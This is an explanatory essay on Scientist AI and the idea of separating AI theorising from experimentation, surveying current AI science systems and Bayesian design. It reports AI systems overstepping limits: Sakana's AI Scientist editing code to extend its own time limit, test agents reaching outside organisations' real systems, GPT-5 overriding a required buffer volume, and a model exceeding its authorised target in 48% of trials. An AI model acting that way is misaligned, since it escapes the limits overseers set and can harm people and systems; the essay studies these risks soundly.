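# Can AI do science safely if it proposes theories but runs no experiments?

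## What exactly would be separated from what?

Scientists now use artificial intelligence (AI) at almost every stage of research, to find patterns in data, suggest explanations, plan experiments and, when it is connected to laboratory robots, carry them out. A system that does at least one of these jobs is an *AI science system*. Some researchers propose that such a system should only explain existing data, put forward theories and perhaps suggest experiments. People, or machines with narrow functions, would choose the experiments and run them. The researchers hope this would speed up science without anyone having to build an AI with goals of its own. The most developed proposal of this kind is Scientist AI, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the nonprofit LawZero.

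Theory could be separated from experiment at several points in the research process, and the choice of point affects which dangers the separation guards against.

### One turn of the research cycle

*Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* (Tobias and Wahab, 2025) describes the scientific method as a cycle. Researchers form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, run the experiments, analyse the data, and use the results to form new hypotheses.

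The search for a better battery material is a convenient example. Batteries with a lithium metal electrode could store a lot of energy for their weight, but the lithium keeps reacting with the electrolyte, the substance that carries ions between the electrodes, which wears out the cells. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep active learning and knowledge transfer for rapid discovery*, looked for electrolytes that would make these cells last longer. Each recipe combined one of four lithium salts, at one of three concentrations, with two of six solvents and either one of three additives or none. That makes 4 × 3 × 15 × 4 = 720 recipes, and they had 32 channels for testing cells.

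The cycle starts from data, in this case cell lifetimes. A lifetime is the number of times a cell charged and discharged before it short-circuited or its voltage went past a set limit. The data are noisy, and swapping a single ingredient can change the lifetime abruptly.

The next step is to propose theories, and many theories will fit a few dozen lifetimes. The lifetimes might depend on the film that forms on the surface of the lithium, or on the way solvent molecules arrange themselves around the lithium ions. Battery chemists use both explanations. In place of a theory, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that gives each of the 720 recipes a predicted lifetime and a measure of how uncertain that prediction is. Whether one uses theories or a model like this, the step should produce a spread of probabilities over the competing explanations, taking the data into account. Statisticians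 call these probabilities the *posterior*.

Then a person or an AI has to choose an experiment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls an experiment informative if its result is likely to reduce the uncertainty over theories. Suppose the film theory and the solvent theory are equally likely. A certain recipe would give a long-lived cell with probability 90% if the film theory is true and 10% if the solvent theory is true. If the cell lasts, the probability of the film theory rises from 50% to 90%, and if it fails, the probability of the solvent theory rises by the same amount. Either way, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. A recipe for which both theories predict the same lifetime would leave the probabilities at 50% each, even if it made a very good battery.

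Hong and colleagues used a different principle to choose which recipes to test, because they wanted a long-lived battery more than a true theory. Their algorithm randomly picks one version of the model from those that are plausible given the data, and recommends the recipes that look best under that version. Over many draws, it recommends some recipes because they are promising and others because little is known about them.

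Execution is the slow part, because someone has to mix the electrolyte, assemble the cells and cycle them until they fail. Ritesh Kumar of the University of Chicago, whose team ran a similar search, said in Dailing's article for the university that a single experiment can take weeks or months. His team started from 58 data points and a virtual list of a million candidate electrolytes, and found four new solvents that rival the best existing ones.

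The results go back into the data and the cycle begins again. After three cycles, Hong and colleagues had electrolytes that tripled the average lifetime of their test cells. They did 4.4% of the testing that a thorough trial of all 720 recipes would have required.

### Automating the thinking and automating the handling

Automated science can mean automating judgements about what the data mean, which theory is likelier and what to test next, or automating physical work such as pipetting, heating and measuring. Tobias and Wahab call the first "software autonomy" and the second "hardware autonomy", following an earlier review that grades laboratories on each scale separately. The hardware scale runs from manual experiments to a laboratory that people only restock and maintain. A laboratory's position on the software scale depends on who sets the range of possible experiments and who picks from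 that range. In the battery search, people drew up the 720 recipes and an algorithm picked among them.

A laboratory can be highly automated without being autonomous. *A bridge between trust and control*, a paper on software for battery research, describes a robot that routinely assembles coin-sized cells in batches of 32. The team used it to study how quickly cells lose capacity at different charging voltages. The robot assembles the cells in the same way whatever the measurements show. According to *The Alchemist, the Scientist, and the Robot*, a review of polymer laboratories, standard automation runs fixed protocols, whereas a "self-driving" laboratory changes its plan as results come in. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* draws the same distinction and warns that people often conflate automation with autonomy. A self-driving laboratory adds a *closed loop*, in which one system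 chooses an experiment, has it run, reads the result and chooses the next with no human decision in between.

Software was theorising without a robot as early as the 1960s. The DENDRAL project at Stanford University wrote software that worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, a technique that breaks molecules up and weighs the fragments. Its successor in the 1970s, Meta-DENDRAL, used known structures and their measurements to derive general rules about which chemical bonds break. Tobias and Wahab count DENDRAL as the first machine-learning software capable of forming scientific hypotheses.

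They also observe that laboratory robots almost never do anything that would be impossible for a human worker, and they conclude that software autonomy matters more for scientific progress. If that is right, having the AI theorise while people run the experiments keeps the more valuable part of automation, though the work would be somewhat slower.

### Why the line does not run between laboratory and computer

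An experiment is any action that someone or something takes to get new data, and much of what happens on a computer fits that description. Keeping the AI out of the laboratory but letting it do whatever it likes on a computer would therefore not stop it from running experiments. Customers of cloud laboratories, for example, submit experiments as code over the internet, and machines in a distant building carry them out and send back the data. An AI with access to such a service could mix an electrolyte by writing a short program.

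Code can affect the outside world without a laboratory. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, review incidents in which AI agents ran code on machines that their operators believed to be isolated, and reached the real systems of outside organisations. (An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others.) The agents were taking tests, and the code they ran was not supposed to affect anything beyond the test.

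A simulation of battery solvents on a truly isolated computer belongs with theory, because apart from using electricity, it affects the world only when somebody reads the result. Each step of research should therefore be classified by what it can reach, though the incidents suggest that operators can be wrong about this.

### Three places to cut

Well before Scientist AI, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined the idea of a powerful AI that only answers questions, which they called an Oracle AI, in *Thinking inside the box*. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. Later proposals for AI in science are more specific about where in the research cycle the AI should stop, and that point has changed over time.

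**The separation could be between proposing theories and choosing experiments.** Bengio's May 2023 post *AI Scientists* models its proposed system on "ideal non-experimental scientists", who only generate theories. He compares the system to a pure physicist who reads everything, including reports of other people's experiments, but never runs one. In the battery search, such a system would receive the lifetimes of the cells tested so far and return explanations of them, and the chemists would decide for themselves what to mix next. Bengio contrasts it with "executives" and "experimentalists", meaning powerful autonomous systems that act in the world, and suggests banning these unless someone proves them safe.

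This is the strictest of the separations, but it isn't quite complete, because a theory that makes a surprising prediction about one untested recipe more or less specifies the next experiment.

**Between choice and execution.** In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues also let the AI propose experiments. Their Scientist AI assigns probabilities to theories and uses them to generate informative experiments. Humans then perform or simulate those experiments and collect the new data. In battery research, the system would produce a list of recipes, and a chemist would read it, remove anything dangerous and test the rest. The protection this gives depends heavily on how carefully the chemist reviews the list, because a chemist who mixes every recipe unread is carrying out the system's choices without checking them.

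**Between results and further training.** Most current AI systems go through a stage of training that rewards outputs if they lead to something the developers or users like. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, rule this out for the part of Scientist AI that estimates probabilities. They require its training to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that no training signal may depend on what happens in the world after people use the system's answers.

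The requirement allows the system to learn from experiments. Suppose that it recommends a recipe and the resulting cell survives 300 cycles. The developers can add this result to the data that the system has to explain, but they must not give the system a better score because its recommendation worked. Bengio and colleagues define the condition for a fixed set of data, whereas research keeps adding data, partly from experiments that the system suggested. One can treat each round as a fresh start with a new fixed set, but the system's earlier suggestions would still have helped to decide what is in it. An argument about fixed data does not settle whether that influence is harmless.

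These separations are independent of each other. A company could have human chemists approve and run every experiment, then retrain its system to make more suggestions like those that succeeded. This would keep the choice of experiments separate from their execution, but it wouldn't keep results out of training. Conversely, a closed-loop laboratory could use a model whose training has ended. The model would receive each new result in its next prompt, and nobody would retrain it to reward success, but robots would carry out its choices without human approval.

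### Intelligence, affordances and goals

To say what each separation is good for, we need an account of what makes an AI system dangerous. Bengio and colleagues (2025) break agency into three parts, each a matter of degree.

*Intelligence* is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it, including by reasoning. *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, gives the examples of a scale that can only display a weight, a chess robot that can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access that can send emails and execute code. *Goal-directedness* is the capacity to have preferences about how the world turns out and to favour behaviour that serves them. The test is whether a system prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine meets this test because it plays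 to win. A program trained only to assign accurate probabilities to categories has no such preference, but its makers would give it one if they counted errors on one category double for no reason in the data.

In the battery search, this distinction can be subtle. A model trained only to predict cell lifetime is rewarded for an accurate prediction whether or not the cell lasts. If the same model were trained to make cells last, a short-lived cell would count as a failure. The two versions would usually produce similar lists of recipes.

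Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three parts to pose the danger that most concerns them, loss of control, in which humans can no longer stop or correct an AI system, perhaps irreversibly. They argue that removing any one part removes most kinds of loss-of-control risk. A highly intelligent system with strong goals cannot affect anything if it has no means of acting, and one that has every means of acting but no goals has no reason to push events in any particular direction.

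The logic is hard to fault, but "take away" suggests all or nothing, and the parts come in degrees. A useful system's affordances in particular never quite reach zero, because people act on its answers. The 2025 paper concedes that even an AI confined to a sealed computer can affect the world through its human operators. Fornasiere and colleagues claim more cautiously that removing any one part "substantially reduces" the risks. Scientist AI's designers accordingly want to limit two of the three parts, narrowing its affordances and eliminating its goals, while leaving its intelligence as high as possible.

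The cuts in the research cycle correspond to these parts. Taking the choice of experiment or its execution away from the AI reduces its affordances. Keeping results out of the training signal is meant to limit its goal-directedness. Because affordances cannot be reduced to zero, much of the case for Scientist AI depends on the AI having no goals, and so on how its developers train it. Who carries out the experiments matters less to that case than the phrase "runs no experiments" suggests.

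### Three ways to do harm

An AI science system can go wrong in ways other than loss of control. In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio distinguished harm that an AI intends from harm it causes by mistake and from harm caused by people who misuse a capable AI.

A system with its own goals might bias its answers to serve them, which is the harm the proposal is meant to prevent. If a battery model came to favour one line of research, it could overstate the promise of some recipes and understate the risks of others, and each answer would look like an ordinary estimate.

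People could misuse the system even if it had no flaws. A system that can explain why one electrolyte is stable can presumably explain why another mixture explodes. The 2025 paper lists bioweapons, explosives and tailored propaganda among the things a user might seek from a Scientist AI. It adds that someone could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal and then carrying out the answers.

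A model can cause harm through an honest mistake, even if neither it nor its user has bad motives. Its data might contain no example of a certain solvent overheating, so it rates a recipe as safe, a chemist trusts the rating, and the battery cell catches fire. Bengio worries less about this kind of error because it tends to be small. He said in the talk that a mistake might kill somebody, but getting rid of humanity would take many coordinated actions over a long period, which implies intent. This argument is plausible for a battery but weaker for experiments in which the effects of one error could spread, such as those with a pathogen.

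The safety argument in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues covers a predictor that has developed hidden goals. It explicitly excludes honest mistakes and human misuse. Keeping results out of the training signal offers no direct protection against either, but a person who reads the proposed experiments before anyone runs them may offer some. For example, a chemist can refuse to mix an explosive recipe if they recognise the danger and do not want to cause an explosion.

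## How far do today's AI science systems keep the two apart?

People still do the physical work in most AI science systems. The systems differ more in who decides what to test and who interprets the results. Some let the AI do both, and a few also let it run the experiments, either as code or through robots. Where a system does separate theory from experiment, the separation mostly reflects what its developers could automate, and none of them set out to build a theorist without goals.

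### Narrow predictors

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It learned from shapes that biologists had already worked out in the laboratory. Biologists decide which protein to look up, whether to trust the prediction and what to do next, so theory and experiment are about as separate here as they can be. But AlphaFold theorises only in a limited sense, because it predicts the shape without explaining why the protein folds that way.

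Other narrow models design new proteins, which brings them closer to choosing experiments, since a design is a suggestion about what to make and test. OpenAI built one of them, GPT-4b micro, with Retro Biosciences, a company that works on ageing. Retro's scientists wanted better versions of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, so they made the model's designs and tested them in human cells. More than 30% of its versions of one protein, SOX2, were better than the natural protein at switching on markers of stem cells. OpenAI cautions in *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences* that scores computed without laboratory tests are "often of limited value" for protein models, because a better score may not mean a more useful model. The developers therefore needed Retro's laboratory to find out how good the model was.

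Some narrow models also offer explanations. Arc Institute's *BioReason-Pro* describes a system that predicts a protein's function and writes out its reasoning from the protein's parts and partners. Researchers can then judge whether the prediction is worth an experiment. The developers tuned the system by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model is scored on its answers and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored well. Here the score depended on agreement with facts about proteins that experiments had already established. This training seems compatible with the consequence-invariant training that Bengio and colleagues require, because nothing that happens after people use the answers affects the score.

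General-purpose AI has not made these specialised models obsolete. UW Medicine's *Researchers achieve major advance in protein design* (October 2026) announced an open-source model that does better than its predecessors on difficult design problems.

### Hypotheses for people to test

Google's AI co-scientist, now called Co-Scientist, takes a research goal and returns ranked hypotheses with proposals for testing them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes how several AI agents generate, criticise and refine hypotheses, with a tournament to determine which ones the system develops further. According to automated evaluations, the hypotheses keep improving as the system uses more computing time.

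The laboratory tests described in *AI co-scientist, an agent that generates research hypotheses, aiding drug discovery* were small. Google's researchers asked the system for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and showed experts the 30 highest-ranked proposals. The experts chose five for testing, and three of those killed leukaemia cells. For liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver, experts picked three of 15 proposals, and two of them reduced the scarring significantly without harming other cells.

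Three successes out of five is a good result, but some of the credit belongs to the experts, who discarded 25 of the system's 30 proposals. Nobody knows how many of the discarded proposals would have worked. To separate the system's contribution from the experts', researchers would have to test a random sample of its proposals or let the experts choose five drugs without the system.

In a third test, Co-Scientist proposed an explanation of how microbes become resistant to antibiotics. A team at Imperial College London had already confirmed the same explanation in the laboratory but not yet published it. The result attracted a lot of attention in early 2025, but New Scientist then reported that the system had received a 2023 paper by the same team that contained an important part of the answer. José Penadés, who led the Imperial team, told the magazine that all the pieces had been in print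 and the system had put them together. That makes the result less surprising, though combining other people's published findings is just what Bengio's "non-experimental scientist" would do.

The hypotheses are modest. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes most of them as taking the form "this drug will work for that", and notes that all the published evidence comes from biology. Still, Co-Scientist comes close to the version of the proposal in which the AI suggests experiments and people decide which to run. The experts in the leukaemia test made a real choice, rejecting five proposals for every one they accepted.

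### Systems that read the data or run the code

Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, also interprets laboratory results. Its developers used it to look for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping certain retinal cells clear away debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, people tested them, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. The search led to ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for another eye disease. Robin also suggested a follow-up study of how the drug works, which pointed to a possible new drug target. The finding comes from experiments on cells, and Nature Asia reports that any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

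Both Google and FutureHouse stress that a scientist would always be involved, but the scientist has less to decide with Robin. Its developers say it produced all the hypotheses, experimental plans and data analyses in the main text of their paper. People did the work that robots do in a closed loop, with the important difference that they could refuse it.

Kosmos runs no new experiments. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, introduced it in November 2025. A user supplies a dataset and a goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours reading papers, analysing the data and forming hypotheses. An average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Independent scientists checked statements from its reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. Kosmos is close to a theorist that works from existing data. But no person can approve 42,000 lines of code as they run,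 so its safety depends on what the computer running them can access.

The AI Scientist, which the Japanese company Sakana AI introduced in 2024, does research on machine learning, where the experiments are programs and need no laboratory. It generates an idea, writes and runs the code, interprets the results and writes a paper, so the loop is fully closed. Sakana AI reported that when experiments exceeded their time limit, the system sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In 2025 the company submitted three papers by a later version to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, with the organisers' consent. One received scores high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it as planned.

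A general model can also direct narrow ones. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test in which its model Claude designed small proteins, each meant to bind to one of 16 larger target proteins. Claude decided which specialist design programs to install and run, and two outside companies made and tested the proteins (Vonk 2026, *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*). Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets. One target clumped together and gave no usable measurement, but at least one design worked for 14 of the other 15.

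The achievement is real, but how much of it was Claude's is debatable. In *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, Horsman (2026) credits much of it to the specialist programs and to the instructions that Anthropic gave Claude. The instructions were about 30,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word) and covered which tools to use, what could go wrong and which scores to trust. He thinks the new part is that someone without expertise in protein design can now direct such a search in ordinary language. If he is right, the people who wrote the instructions had already made many of the experimental decisions, and Claude carried them out as a very capable technician would.

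### Closed-loop laboratories

OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, went furthest in handing the research cycle over to AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) explains that they did this because repeating the cycle is the slow part in much of biology, and an automated laboratory is meant to speed it up.

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how the companies looked for a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents without living cells. GPT-5 designed recipes for plates with 384 tiny wells. A program checked that each design followed the rules and that the equipment could carry it out. Ginkgo's robots then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm and measured how much of a fluorescent test protein each mixture produced.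 The measurements went back to GPT-5, which wrote notebook entries about its findings and designed the next plates.

Over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes on 480 plates in this way. The best recipe made the test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 per gram of the best published recipe. The team also tried one of the top recipes on twelve other proteins, and a sensitive test detected nine of them.

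People did more than load the machines. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols. When GPT-5's notebook entries pointed to large differences between wells that should have been identical, they changed the stock solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. They bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. After the third round, they improved the cell extract and switched to a different DNA template for the protein. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and a paper describing the record it was supposed to beat. Performance jumped in the next round, but these changes came together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

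It is also unclear how much of the cost saving came from GPT-5's reasoning. The ingredients that the model mainly varied account for only about $34 of the $276 saved per gram. Nearly all the rest came from the cell extract and the DNA. Ginkgo's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, and it used less of them than the earlier record recipe had. GPT-5's recipes could still save money on these by raising the yield, which spreads the cost of the extract over more protein. Measuring the contribution of the model's reasoning would require a comparison in which people or an ordinary search algorithm chose recipes for the same robots.

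In this laboratory, people did not routinely approve GPT-5's designs before the robots ran them. The laboratory relied instead on limiting what GPT-5 could choose. It could combine listed ingredients in permitted volumes but could not write its own robot protocols. Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode a required buffer volume to make room for other ingredients. In the other, a faulty unit conversion left only two sugars in every well. The staff discovered both flaws after the robots had run the plates, and tightened the check after the first. Finding the flaws that late wasted only a plate or two in work on a fluorescent protein, but it would be unacceptable with more dangerous materials.

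The automated analysis in a robot laboratory can also be wrong. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the X-ray measurements in 2024 and concluded that none of the compounds was new. One main reason they gave was that automated analysis of such measurements was not yet reliable. A chemist who only approved the experiments in advance would not have caught such errors.

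The systems divide the work as follows.

| System | Who chooses the experiment? | Who runs it? | Who reads the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | People | People | People |
| Co-Scientist | Experts, from the system's ranked proposals | People | People |
| Robin | Robin proposes, people can refuse | People | Robin, checked by people |
| Kosmos | Kosmos, within a dataset that people supply | Kosmos runs analyses but collects no new data | Kosmos, then people |
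| The AI Scientist | The system | The system, as code | The system |
| GPT-5 at Ginkgo | GPT-5, from a list of permitted ingredients | Robots that people load | GPT-5 |

### How good is the theorising on its own?

An AI that leaves experiments to others should be good at the parts of science that need no laboratory. The best models are now excellent at one of these, calculation in theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists, such as adapting a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to write and run programs, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the specialists checked and found the errors in their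 own solutions.

GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems without web access. Chandra and colleagues ran each test only once and regard differences of this size as within the statistical uncertainty. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to limit an AI's tools and access, since a model can do expert calculations on an offline computer with little loss in performance.

With web access, GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem, which required working backwards from data to a law. The task was to find a differential equation that would produce a given curve. None of the five AI systems in the study solved it. Chandra and colleagues included it because researchers face similar situations, with imprecise data and unknown physics behind them. The solution depends partly on a play on the terms in the question, so this single failure is weak evidence about whether the model can find laws. The 49 problems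 it solved are also weak evidence, because they mostly require applying known methods to new cases.

Chandra and colleagues argue that calculation comes late in physics, after someone has constructed a theory, asked a good question about it and made that question calculable. In their experience, current agents are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard, and they dwell on uninteresting details when asked for new problems. Chandra and colleagues say they cannot quantify this impression.

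A model can contribute before the calculation stage, as an example from particle physics shows. *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how physicists working with OpenAI studied collisions of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The physicists chose the problem and worked out the formulas for small numbers of gluons by hand, but the formulas became unmanageable as the number grew. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and conjectured a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then proved it in about 12 hours, and the physicists verified the result. Generalizing from a few worked cases is a form of theory generation, and it needed no experiment here because a proof could settle whether the formula was right.

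Claims in biology can seldom be settled by proof. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general-purpose models can design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. In the first laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, and specialised models supplied the sequences and selected the candidates. The laboratory detected binding for 35 of 322 designs (10.9%), with at least one success for every target, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026). The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, had reported a rate of 19%, but rates from separate studies are only roughly comparable.

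GPT-6 did much better at altering proteins that already worked. In a second test, it rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions bound to their targets. It also redesigned fragments of five antibodies used as drugs, and 179 of 272 new versions still bound. On a computer-only benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model scored 43.7% to RFdiffusion's 27.8%, but laboratory tests have not yet confirmed that advantage. The 287 failures in the first test show that much work remains after a model proposes its best designs.

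These results don't fully settle whether a model can discover laws unlike anything in its training data. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) tried to test this in five simulated worlds, covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference, each with hidden laws very different from those on Earth. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) describes the system it tested, Albert, which runs various language models in roles such as theorist and technician. Because remembering textbooks would not be enough, Albert had to use simulated instruments and work out the laws by trial and error. In a further test, it looked for the best way to mix 40 base compounds, incurred a penalty for every experiment and had to decide when to stop.

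ARIA found that the leading models had improved sharply over the previous six months, though unevenly across models and worlds. It also compared four versions of Albert, from one that only used the instruments to one that could also write its own optimisation code and keep a long-term memory. The extra features brought almost no automatic benefit, which suggests that the ability to infer rules comes mostly from the underlying model.

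This is good evidence that models can work out some rules they have never seen. It is weaker evidence that they could do so without running experiments, because Albert chose its own experiments, and a system that can choose informative ones gets data that make the law easier to find. To test the proposal directly, ARIA could give a model a fixed record of someone else's experiments in the same worlds and compare the laws it infers with Albert's.

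### The models underneath

Apart from the narrow predictors, these systems mostly consist of a general language model and a scaffold, which is ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly and gives it tools. Removing the robot or the tools would change the scaffold but not the model.

Developers first train such models to predict text, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make them better at solving problems, completing tasks with tools and giving answers that people like. Some of this training resembles BioReason-Pro's, such as rewarding a model for correctly answering a fixed physics problem. But training that scores a model on whether a user was satisfied, or whether a series of actions achieved its purpose, is not consequence-invariant. Developers therefore can't cite this training as a reason to think the model has no real-world goals, though the training doesn't prove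 that it has them.

Companies could also train models on laboratory results. In the Ginkgo experiment, GPT-5 was given the measurements to design the next plates, but Smith and colleagues say that a laboratory like theirs produces enough data for reinforcement learning. If a company rewarded a model for finding cheap recipes, disconnecting it from the robots afterwards would not undo that training.

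OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what it has permission to do, which would worry a laboratory. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, the model that did so well at physics, never did. This large improvement on one test came from training an agent better. Scientist AI's designers instead want a predictor with no task of its own to pursue, which they would have to train differently from the start.

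## How could an AI propose theories and experiments without running any?

Scientist AI would do science with two components, one that proposes explanations of the data and one that gives the probability that a statement is true. Bengio and colleagues changed the components' names and some of their duties between 2025 and 2026, but in both designs the answer to a question is a probability. Choosing an experiment then means doing arithmetic on these probabilities, and people carry out the experiment.

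### Weighing theories

In the 2025 design, a *world model* takes in observations and generates theories of what caused them, written in ordinary or formal language. Each theory is a network of causes and effects, like the two theories of why some lithium batteries outlast others. In the film theory, the additive affects which film forms on the lithium, and the film affects how fast the lithium wears out. In the solvent theory, the solvents affect how molecules arrange themselves around the lithium ions, and this arrangement affects the wear. Because both theories are about causes, a chemist can use them to predict what changing only one ingredient would do.

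The world model isn't meant to pick a winner. It should produce a posterior over all the theories, which follows from Bayes' rule:

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

Here T is a theory, D is the data, and the vertical bar means "given". P(D | T) is the *likelihood*, the probability of getting these data if the theory is true. P(T) is the *prior*, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. P(D) is the same for every theory and only makes the probabilities add up to 1. A theory's probability after seeing the data is therefore proportional to its prior multiplied by its likelihood.

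Bengio and colleagues base the prior on length. If L(T) is the number of bits it takes to write the theory down, then

P(T) ∝ 2^(−L(T))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Every extra bit halves the prior, so a theory that is ten bits longer than its rival starts out 1,024 times less probable. It can recover by predicting better. Suppose the shorter theory treats a series of yes-or-no results as coin tosses, while the longer one predicts each of them with certainty. Every correct prediction doubles the odds in favour of the longer theory. The two are level after ten results, and after twenty the longer theory is 1,024 times more probable. This is Occam's razor with an exact price for each complication.

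However, a theory's length, and therefore its penalty, depends on the language it is written in. The solvent theory is shorter in a language that has a single word for the arrangement of molecules around an ion. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and leave it open. The choice matters little when there are plenty of data, but with a few dozen battery lifetimes it could determine which theory ranks first.

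Bayes' rule also compares only the theories it is given. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues require that the system could consider at least one correct causal model. They defend this requirement by allowing models to be computer programs of any length, which should cover every known scientific theory. The system can then express the right theory, but it still has to find it.

### Averaging over theories

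The second component in the 2025 design is the *inference machine*, which answers questions. It receives a pair (X, Y), where X is a question with some context and Y is a possible answer, and it returns the probability that Y is correct. To get this probability, one takes the prediction of each theory and weights it by the theory's posterior:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D), summed over all theories T

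(If X itself contains evidence about the theories, the weights have to take that into account too.)

Suppose a chemist asks whether a new electrolyte will overheat. The film theory and the solvent theory are equally probable, but the probability of overheating is 0.1% under the first and 20% under the second. The average is about 10%, high enough that a careful chemist would take precautions. A system that used only the film theory would report 0.1%, even though the data support the solvent theory just as well. Bengio and colleagues argue that ordinary methods of training neural networks often cause this kind of overconfidence, because a network that represents only one good explanation scores as well as one that represents several.

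LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which such a system receives the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and outputs 0.05, the probability that the statement is true. A language model also calculates probabilities, but of the next word. The many ways to write that it will rain share the probability among them, while a popular falsehood can be very probable text.

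### Estimating what nobody can calculate

No computer can add up the predictions of all possible theories. An example in the 2025 paper shows that even everyday questions become difficult. It is easy to work out how likely the grass is to be wet if it is raining, but working out how likely it is to be raining if the grass is wet requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and every combination of these.

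The proposed solution is to train a neural network to estimate the answer. Most of the computation then happens once, during training, and each later question takes little computation to answer. One technique for this is the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce items in proportion to a score. For theories, the score is the prior times the likelihood, which a computer can calculate for one theory without considering the others. If the film theory scores three times as high as the solvent theory, a well-trained network will propose both, but the film theory three times as often.

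The inference machine can then practise on imaginary cases that the world model generates. Bengio and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network, and the program AlphaGo became superhuman by practising on games generated from the rules. The laws of physics are similarly short, but calculating their consequences for a large molecule takes a great deal of computation. Real data would therefore be needed mainly to find the right theory, and computing power could then be used to train the inference machine to work out what the theory implies.

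This only works if the world model finds good theories. Bengio and colleagues compare the search to mapping the world's mountains with poor eyesight and an altimeter. The climber knows the height of every place they have visited, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. As a partial remedy, the researchers would give the system every theory human scientists have proposed, so that it doesn't overlook a known one. That is sensible, but it doesn't help the system find new theories, which are what one would most want from an AI theorist.

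### From "X" to "someone claimed X"

Battery lifetimes are measurements, but much of what people know about the world exists only as text. Text contains errors, lies and jokes, and its authors had their own purposes. A model that learns to imitate it may pick up all of this.

The 2026 design therefore rewrites the training data before training, a step LawZero calls *contextualization*. This step sorts every record into one of two kinds. A *factual observation* is a direct measurement, the output of a program that somebody ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is a *communication act*, a record that a certain source said something at a certain time and place. For example, "Hello!" becomes "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'", which can be true or false even though the greeting itself can't.

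Fornasiere and colleagues illustrate the idea with Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. They also imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". Each new copy would make an ordinary language model more inclined to repeat the sentence. A system trained on the rewritten data would only learn more about the people who write such things.

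The system treats the truth of a claim as a *latent variable*, something that nobody observes directly and the system has to infer. For every record that someone claimed X, Bengio and colleagues require the system to consider "X is true" as a possible cause of the claim. It can also consider other causes, such as the author's interests. This trains the system to judge truth even in fields where nearly all the records are claims. It also lets a user ask whether X is true, rather than what people would say about X.

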